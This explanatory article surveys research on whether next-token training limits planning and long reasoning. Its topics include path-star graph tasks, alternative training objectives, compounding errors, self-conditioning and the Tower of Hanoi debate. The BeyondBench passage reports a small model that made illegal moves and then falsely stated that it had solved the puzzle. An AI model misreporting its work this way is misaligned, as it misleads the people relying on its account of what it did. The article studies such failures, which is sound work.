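Researchers have proposed several other objectives that train a model to predict more than the next token. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) train two networks together, one reading a text forwards from the beginning and the other backwards from the end. From a beginning and an ending, the model predicts the token right after the beginning and the token right before the ending.

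Suppose the vector for the beginning of a text is enough to predict the final token, then the one before it given the final token, and so on back. That vector must then contain everything the model needs to write the rest, a complete summary called a belief state. Hu and colleagues prove that an ideal model of this kind has a belief state, whereas an ideal next-token predictor doesn't need one because it can look up information when it becomes relevant.

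They also prove that, once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the first node is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Parity is notoriously hard to learn through the gradual adjustments used in training because changing any bit changes the answer. The belief-state transformer solved all three of their graph types, including one with paths of length 20. Without the backward network or the extra prediction, it did no better than guessing.

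*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduced next-latent prediction, which adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. An ideal model trained this way also has a belief state, but doesn't need a second transformer. The method solved close to 100% of graphs with up to seven arms and seven nodes per path, the largest size tested. The belief-state transformer began to fail at that size. The task was harder than in Hu and colleagues' experiments because Teoh and colleagues used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs instead of generating new ones throughout training.

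One of their experiments resembles the question about the key. A two-layer transformer learned to track rearrangements of five items over 12 steps, but couldn't go beyond that. The small network, which updates a single vector at each step, learned a reusable update from this transformer and continued to 36 steps with more than 95% accuracy.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) proposes token-order prediction, which requires less precision. The model ranks the tokens in its vocabulary by how soon each will next appear. At the centre of the example graph, it has to rank 8, 2 and 7 ahead of all the nodes on the other arms, so every token on the correct arm helps to identify the first one. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for small transformers that Zuhri and colleagues trained on 300,000 graphs.

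| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Next token and token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing an arm at random would give 20%, and the models that scored near 20 failed in the way that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe. The two scores of 0.1 are far below that, so those models evidently hadn't learned even to follow an arm, which is a different failure.

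### The cost to ordinary prediction

To test whether methods that help on small graphs make models worse at other tasks, Teoh and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The table combines these models' scores with those of small models trained only on Countdown. The multi-token model predicts one extra token, and the next-latent model predicts one step ahead.

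| Training objective | Countdown (%) | Perplexity on web text | Average of eight benchmarks (%) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.1 | 10.52 | 58.82 | 3.09 |
| Multi-token | 39.2 | 10.90 | 58.73 | 2.80 |
| Next-latent | 54.8 | 10.83 | 58.79 | 3.09 |
| Belief-state transformer | 42.3 | not tested | not tested | 0.89 |

The belief-state transformer took too much compute to pretrain at this scale. Next-latent prediction added almost no time but made ordinary predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83, or about 0.04 bits per token. That increase is larger than the improvement a model gets on books when its context grows from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A developer who compared models only by their average loss would reject the objective that did best on Countdown.

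Scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed, which suggests either that the benchmarks require little planning or that models of this size can't yet use the difference. Longer horizons helped multi-token prediction a lot on Countdown. With eight extra tokens it reached 57.3%, close to the best next-latent score of 58.7%.

Zuhri and colleagues tested models with up to seven billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, multi-token prediction raised perplexity from 7.97 to 8.99, while token-order prediction lowered it to 7.64. The multi-token models had three fewer shared layers, to offset the parameters added for the extra predictions, which probably explains part of their worse result. Token-order prediction had solved every star graph, but it brought no consistent gain on real maths problems that need several steps. It raised the score on school maths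 from 53.5% to 55.6% and lowered it on harder competition problems from 21.7% to 20.4%.

### Is the task or the training at fault?

Frydenlund's 2024 paper reproduced the failure and then changed the form of the task, which originally shuffled all the connections in the input. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and in order, the model learned two-arm graphs in all 11 runs but five-arm graphs in only one. When the question was also placed before the graph, every run succeeded on graphs with up to five arms. Putting the question first did not help when the connections were fully shuffled.

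Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, points out that a shortcut could also explain this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that the format is at fault. If each arm is in one piece, the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of places from the target, without following any connections. Frydenlund therefore interleaved the arms at random while keeping each one in order. Models could still learn the task, so part of the original difficulty is that a token can't attend to later ones. When the connections are shuffled, the next connection may be earlier or later in the list, and a model has to handle both cases.

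With fully shuffled connections, ordinary training still failed, even on graphs of nine nodes and with new examples throughout training. Hiding or randomly replacing some of the correct answer tokens in the input helped. In the example, if 8 is hidden, the model has to find 2 by working back one step from 7. This is a shorter version of the task it faces at the first node, so it can learn the method in pieces. Frydenlund argues that the lack of these shorter tasks is the real cause of the failure, and that the correct prefix does harm by removing them.

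Frydenlund calls the claim that the failure discredits next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". The experiments refute the strong claim that models can't learn this task from next-token prediction. They are weaker evidence against Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation, because hiding part of the prefix changes what those two blame for the failure. The remedies also became less reliable as the graphs grew.

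A larger change is to write out a search before the answer. If the training text first says "7 comes after 2, and 2 comes after 8", the model needs at most one lookup to predict each token, and ordinary training should work for the same reason that reversing the path does. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree that their result doesn't contradict the known benefits of a chain of thought, because in their task the chain comes only after the first node. The search has to be a good one, though. Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues found that writing out a depth-first search, which explores one route to its end before trying another, didn't enable models to learn larger graphs.

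### Much larger models

The models in the path-star experiments are tiny by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they hadn't shown the failure in very large ones. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested models on almost the same task, using branching graphs and no written steps.

GPT-5.4 beat guessing there on branches of five steps. GPT-2 Large failed on graphs with paths of five nodes, which have only four steps, so large models can exceed chance accuracy (one over the number of arms) on graphs of that size. They still have a limit, but it is a few steps higher.

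Those experiments also support Frydenlund's explanation, since small transformers learned long branches only after learning short ones. Ordinary text contains chains of many lengths, so pretraining probably provides some of the shorter chains that the path-star task leaves out.

### From star graphs to long documents

Models fail the path-star task on a graph with five arms and five nodes per path, which takes only about 60 tokens to list. The task doesn't measure the effect of length, so it can't explain why the same question becomes harder in a longer document.

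The result is more relevant to questions whose answer begins with a conclusion. A court judgment, for example, may open with the ruling and then give the reasons. A model trained on such texts has already seen the ruling when it predicts the reasons, so only the few words of the ruling give it practice in deriving one. If someone then asks whether a tenant may end a lease early and wants an immediate yes or no, the model must answer before writing out any reasons, much as it must choose the first step from the centre of the star before writing out the rest of the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about fiction, where an author has to invent the secret behind a betrayal before writing the betrayal. They haven't tested it, and they say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text.

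There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in real documents. The path-star task removes every clue except the connections, while the wording of a contract usually gives some hint of the right answer. Transformers trained in the ordinary way also hold information about tokens several steps ahead, so their training must have taught them more than copying from the previous word.

For the question about Ruth's key, the shortcut can even be the right method. If the model writes down the holders in order before it answers, working out each holder from the previous one leads it to Dora. But if it names the wrong holder in chapter 12, it then uses that wrong name to work out the holder in chapter 14.

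## Do errors accumulate over a long chain of generated steps?

Errors accumulate when each step uses the result of the one before and nothing leads the model to correct a mistake. The rate varies widely, and reasoning models often write more than 20,000 tokens and still reach the right answer. The model's own output also becomes a long context, in which later steps have to find and use earlier results.

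### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that long answers are bound to go wrong:

1. Each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer out of the set of acceptable ones.
2. This probability is the same at every position, and mistakes are independent of one another.
3. No later token can repair a mistake.
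4. An answer of $n$ tokens is therefore right with probability

$$P(\text{right})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.001$, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% at 10,000. Halving $e$ only doubles the length a model can manage.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". But according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he still included the formula in his September 2025 slides and described the problem there as unfixable without a major redesign.

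Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the premises describe real systems. A single score can't settle that, because $e$ can be set to match any one result. For example, Rodionov and colleagues' result for Gemini 3 Flash Preview without Shakespeare (82.8% on maths problems, with about 23,000 tokens of reasoning) fits the formula if $e$ is about 0.000008, or one fatal mistake in about 120,000 tokens. Researchers can test the formula only by comparing answers of different lengths.

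### Can a model recover from a mistake?

A more specific version of the argument starts from teacher forcing. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment by the user Razied about a hypothetical model that writes chess commentary and wrongly says that a player has lost the queen. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has hardly any examples of how to recover, and it continues as if the queen were gone. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. Razied thought that training on text with enough mistakes and corrections would fix it, but that this would take many times more text than the internet contains.

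*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* also gives the most direct reply, that a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and revise it. In that case the probability of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which premise 3 rules out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) checked every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried while reasoning about puzzles. They saw this pattern on moderately hard puzzles, where the model tried wrong solutions first and mostly found the right one later.

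A commenter on the LessWrong post made a different claim, that a model's output becomes exponentially less probable as human text the longer it gets. If the model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, the ratio of the human probability to the model's shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\tau}$, where $n$ is the output's length and $\tau$ is a positive constant. This is true but doesn't show that the output is wrong. A novelist's work would also become exponentially less probable with length under a perfect model of another novelist.

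Miranda suggests replacing premise 3 with a chance of recovery. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. The probability that it is on track after $n$ steps is then

$$P_n=\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e=0.001$ and $r=0.01$, this levels off at 91% as the chain grows. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits better when a model works with a strict checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean.

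Recovering from a mistake is easier in some tasks than in others. In the novel about Ruth's key, a model that starts following the wrong tin will never get back to the right one just by reading on, because the two tins stay separate through every exchange. It would have to reread, or make a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. But a sentence like "Hugh gave the key to Dora" in a later chapter would be enough to correct the mistake.

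Some theoretical work assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and the correct one, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces it. This assumption is reasonable for a list of moves that must all be legal, but it fits a chain of thought badly, because only the final answer has to be right.

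### Does every token matter?

Most tokens in a long answer could change without affecting the result. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates, one for the $k$ key tokens that depend on distant context and one for all the others:

$$P(\text{right})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

The share of key tokens, about 9%, comes from Fang and colleagues' measurements. If each key token has an error rate of $e_{\text{key}}=0.001$ and the other tokens never cause a failure, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right 41% of the time, compared with 0.0045% if every token had that error rate.

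But if key tokens are a fixed share of the answer, the probability of getting them all right still falls toward zero as the answer grows. At 100,000 tokens there would be 9,000 key tokens, and the probability would be about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that $k$ grows more slowly than the answer, or stops growing at some point, but they haven't measured whether it does. The assumption is plausible for an essay that makes one argument at greater length. It fails in the example of the key, because sixty exchanges require sixty correct names no matter how many words the model writes around them.

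Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. In one well-known case this raised accuracy on school maths by 17.9 points. They say uniform errors can't explain such a gain, but independent errors could. If each attempt goes wrong at a different place, the wrong answers will usually differ, so the right answer can be the most common even if most attempts fail.

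### Carrying out a plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures how errors accumulate when a model doesn't need to plan or know any facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is given every word to look up and every number it needs, so any mistake must come from executing the steps.

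All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it can do

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps with a success rate of $s$. For $s=0.5$, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases $H$ from 69 steps to 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one point, although the model could now do tasks ten times as long. This is LeCun's formula seen from the other side, and it makes long chains look much less hopeless if models keep getting slightly more accurate.

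Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model can process in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could process no more than six words. The table shows the results for models that reason before answering. Its last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied errors | Implied success over 60 steps (%) |
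|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 89 |

These models are from 2025. If updating who holds the key is about as easy as adding a two-digit number, GPT-5 could already track the key through sixty exchanges almost without error, provided it found every exchange.

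A sum isn't a strict chain, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the order matters. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices correctly, but with it they again did much better.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

In the running-total task, accuracy per turn fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited mistakes can't explain the decline.

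Accuracy might fall in later turns because the conversation is longer or because the model can see its earlier mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no mistakes, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the history contained more mistakes, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

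Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step didn't remove it.

There are two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may push a model less toward continuing the text and more toward getting the answer right. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Another experiment gives the second reason some support, because ordinary models also did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Hiding the older turns works there because a model needs only the last total to continue a sum. It would be risky with a contract, where a definition from fifty pages earlier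 may matter.

Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma models did better at first, but the checking then used up their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

Something similar seems to happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues estimate from written descriptions of failed runs that repeating earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on a simulated household task. These are manual judgements, and an agent can also repeat an action because it has not found a better one.

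### The Tower of Hanoi

A heated dispute about long chains began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

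Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 99%, the same error rate per move would give a 92% success rate with eight disks, but nearly all of its eight-disk solutions were wrong. The models also tended to make their first mistake after about 40 moves with eight disks but after about 100 with ten.

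Unlucky random choices of tokens did not cause the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed at eight disks. With normal random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed only at nine.

Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. One is that long solutions don't fit into the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes stop early and write that they are stopping. The output limit can't explain most of the failures, because the 255 moves needed for eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop, but in many of the failures they had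 already made an illegal move.

In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen was clearly right to object that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving these impossible cases. They removed them in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

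Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that was surely in the models' training data. Still, the result fits what happened when Shojaee and colleagues supplied the method. The models had the right method but couldn't carry it out for hundreds of moves, which is the kind of execution failure that Sinha and colleagues measured.

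*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without a reasoning phase, was given a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, produced invalid moves for 40 more steps and then stated that all the disks had reached their destination.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than those in the original study. To rule out output limits as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks.

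They take this as evidence of a limit in the model's reasoning, but errors can compound over many short stages just as they can in one long answer. If the model solved the eight-disk puzzle ten moves at a time and got each stage right 95% of the time, it would finish 26% of the puzzles. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. The copies usually avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

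Gemini solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, which take almost 200 crossings. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the pattern repeats. The hardest solvable puzzles had only four or five pairs, with a boat that holds three. The model could evidently repeat an easy step about 200 times, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

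Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results are also old by now, and newer models can probably handle more disks before failing because they execute long chains of steps more reliably. In the running-total test, the same Gemini model managed 120 steps, which would be enough for six disks (63 moves) but not seven (127 moves). GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, which would be enough for 11 disks (2,047 moves). This is only a rough guess, because keeping track of three pegs may be harder than keeping track of a sum.

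### LongCoT

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, tests long chains in a wider range of subjects. Its 2,500 expert-designed problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short input and an answer that a program can check. Solving one takes a network of interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. The best models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

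Since the inputs are short, these models can't have failed because they overlooked something in a long document. They had to keep track of their own intermediate results. But their low scores don't necessarily mean they have a special difficulty with long reasoning. A model that gets 99% of steps right, independently and without corrections, would solve only 9.8% of 231-step problems. We would need the models' accuracy on separate steps to tell whether they did worse than such compounding errors predict, and "tractable" could mean 90% or 99.9%. Both models are now well behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current performance.

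### Reading errors and carrying errors in long documents

In a long document, a model can go wrong either by misreading the text or by losing track of a result it already had. Sinha and colleagues separated these two errors in the running-total task. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly, but it declined much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So most of the difficulty came from combining lookup with keeping the total.

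You can't tell from the final answer alone which kind of error a model made. Suppose it overlooks the exchange in chapter 12 and writes that Dora still has the key. If it makes no other mistake, its notes for chapters 12, 14, 17, 23, 28 and 29 will all be wrong, and it will answer "Hugh". It will have made one reading error, followed by five correct updates from a wrong starting point. A tester should therefore check whether each note follows from the one before, as Sinha and colleagues did, instead of counting wrong names.

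The tester can also replace the model's notes with correct ones up to chapter 23 and ask what happens in chapter 28. If the model still gets it wrong, it has misread or failed to find the exchange. If it succeeds with the corrected notes but often fails with its own, the problem is in carrying results forward.

By this standard, the models that said facts were missing in ProloNg's long deductions were probably making reading errors. The agent that read a machine's vibration correctly and later recorded a different number made a carrying error. A model that can find any passage in a million tokens could still make a carrying error, because the value it needs is in its own notes.

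Rereading can help with both. A model that gets each of sixty updates right 99% of the time names the right holder only about half the time. If it goes back to the text after each update and corrects nine in ten mistakes, the error rate per update falls to 0.1% and it names the right holder 94% of the time. This only works if the check is accurate and the model has room for it, which wasn't the case for the Qwen3 and Gemma models that tried to recheck their sums.

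## Can a model trained to predict text reason?

Next-token training can produce real inference, at least in simple cases. A small network trained only to predict moves in a board game kept track of the board, and a commercial language model identified Texas as the state containing Dallas as a step towards naming its capital, Austin. But models also take shortcuts, and some write out reasoning that had little to do with how they reached their answers.

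Much of the dispute comes from confusing claims about the objective (what lowers the loss), the mechanism (what the network computes) and the behaviour (which answers it gives). "It doesn't reason" is a claim about the mechanism or the behaviour, so it doesn't follow from "It only predicts the next word", which is a claim about the objective.

### Two ways to add

Suppose the training text contains all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One network stores a table of the answers, and another adds the digits and carries. Both predict every answer perfectly, so they have the same loss, and you can't tell which network you have from the training objective or from a test on these sums. You can tell by testing a sum that isn't in the table, such as 347 + 285.

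Next-token training on varied text favours a general method over memorization. If the text contains sums of ten-digit numbers, a complete table of answers would need about $10^{20}$ entries, far more than any model has parameters, so only a network that really adds can keep lowering its loss. But training may not find the general method. Models trained on the path-star task didn't learn to look ahead, although doing so would have lowered their loss.

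### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that predicting text can't lead to understanding. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is about something outside language. To understand an expression is to recover that intent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
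2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn the link.
4. A system that learns only to predict text therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers, A and B. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

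Bender and Koller consider the objection that enough text might let the octopus keep giving sensible replies. They answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a predictor works like the table of sums. If it can learn something more like addition, it can answer messages it has never seen. A participant in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that Bender and Koller's paper also said no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals".

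The argument also covers less than people often assume. Bender and Koller concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner that recognised these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. They also say the argument doesn't cover systems trained on more than text prediction, for example on questions that specify how two passages relate. The leading models of 2026 fall outside the argument as stated, because their outcome training also goes beyond text prediction.

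*Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a critical essay, objects that Bender and Koller's argument depends on one definition of meaning. Bender and Koller anticipated this and replied that any definition has to link language to something outside language. That is reasonable for a word like "coconut", but working out who has Ruth's key requires only relations between sentences in the novel. A model with no concept of a tin could still make all six updates correctly, and that would count as reasoning under the definition used in the key example.

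Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* why fluent output is so convincing. People understand each other by guessing what the speaker means, and they do the same with a model's text even though nobody meant anything by it. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Its warning about readers is a good one for anyone judging a model by how thoughtful its reasoning sounds, but it doesn't show what the network computes.

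Bender has since put the point more strongly. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". As a statement about behaviour, this is false. A random guess about the key is right one time in five, and GPT-5 kept a running total through more than 2,000 additions. She may mean that nothing inside the model connects its answers to the truth. That is a claim about the mechanism, and experiments can test it.

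### The name on the last page

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued the opposite in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word* quotes. Imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit's name is... The argument can be set out like this:

1. The next word is the culprit's name.
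2. Which name it is depends on clues, events and intentions from the whole book.
3. Predicting it well therefore takes a fair amount of reasoning.
4. Training makes models better and better at predicting such words.
5. Their understanding of the text therefore keeps increasing.

The argument is strongest for an ideal predictor. With eight suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 3 bits. If a false clue leads a model to give the real culprit a probability of 1%, its loss is 6.6 bits, while a model that has solved the case and gives the culprit 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. If nothing but the clues identifies the culprit, only a model that uses them can reach the lowest loss.

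Premise 3 is weaker for real books. The model may have read the novel, or a review that gives away the ending. It may also have learned which kinds of character tend to be guilty. And many detectives explain the evidence before they name the culprit, which leaves little to work out. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes the tension detective writers face between making the solution fit the clues and keeping it a challenge for the reader. This partly supports Sutskever's argument, because a writer who sets out to mislead makes the obvious guess less likely to be right. But a model could learn to distrust the obvious suspect without following the plot.

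A more basic problem with premise 4 is that the culprit's name, like the name of the person with the key, hardly affects the average loss over a whole novel, so a model can predict text very well without getting the name right. Better average prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at solving mysteries. Sutskever's argument shows that the objective rewards reasoning, but experiments are needed to show whether training produces it.

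One could test the argument by changing a clue so that a different suspect is guilty, and checking whether the predicted name changes. *Can language models predict the next twist in a story* (2024) proposes a broader test that doesn't penalise a model for failing to match the author's style. The model reads a novel about 900 words at a time, with a recap of earlier events, and predicts what will happen next. The tester compares this prediction with the model's own summary of the next passage. A wrong prediction wouldn't prove much, though, because a story can often continue in several sensible ways.

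### Traces of prediction in simple tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, take a position between these two. They accept that models can do tasks very different from continuing text, but argue that being trained to predict text still affects how well they do them. They compare this to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. They expect a model trained to predict Internet text to do worse when the task is rare or the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

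Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". A shift of 13 is common on the Internet because people use it to hide spoilers, and a shift of three is famous because Julius Caesar used it. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions of several tasks.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy (%) | Rare version | Accuracy (%) |
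|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse order | 32 |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so sorting in reverse isn't difficult in itself. The model also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to identify letters is unlikely to explain its errors.

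To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to make a third set. They encoded all three sets with the same cipher, using a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

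Bayes' rule gives a possible explanation:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Only one output fits the cipher exactly, so $P(\text{output})$ shouldn't matter. But if the model is slightly uncertain about the letters, it will tend to choose words that make an ordinary sentence. Suppose the letters alone make "climbing" nine times as likely as "building", but the rest of the sentence makes "building" 20 times as likely as "climbing". The right word, "climbing", then gets a probability of only 31%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they do it.

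The tests used no special prompting, and the conclusion is that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also reports the effects in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether outcome training removes the traces, using OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They found that it mostly removed the effect of rare tasks. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters. The effect returned in harder tests, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. The effect of improbable answers remained large, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable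 sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Two more recent studies use the same ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions for a task. These instructions helped most on rare shifts, and also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at low effort, probably because they explain what to do when a letter is shifted past the end of the alphabet. Some of GPT-4's trouble with rare shifts was probably that it didn't use a method it could have carried out if told to. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses coded messages that give no evidence for any particular shift, so the model's answer shows which shifts it is already biased toward.

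Almost any training on the same text, not just next-token prediction, could make a model better at common tasks than rare ones, because practice helps whatever the objective. The pull towards probable answers is more specific to systems that learned to produce likely text. A sensible reader also favours probable words when deciphering bad handwriting, so this pull doesn't show an absence of reasoning. But it makes a model unreliable when the right answer is improbable. If a lease has a notice period of 37 days and the model reads the clause imperfectly, it would probably report 30 days, a common notice period, more often than 44.

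### Board positions, Texas and a rabbit

The clearest evidence about mechanisms comes from a network trained only to predict the next token. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with each move written only as the name of a square. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves.

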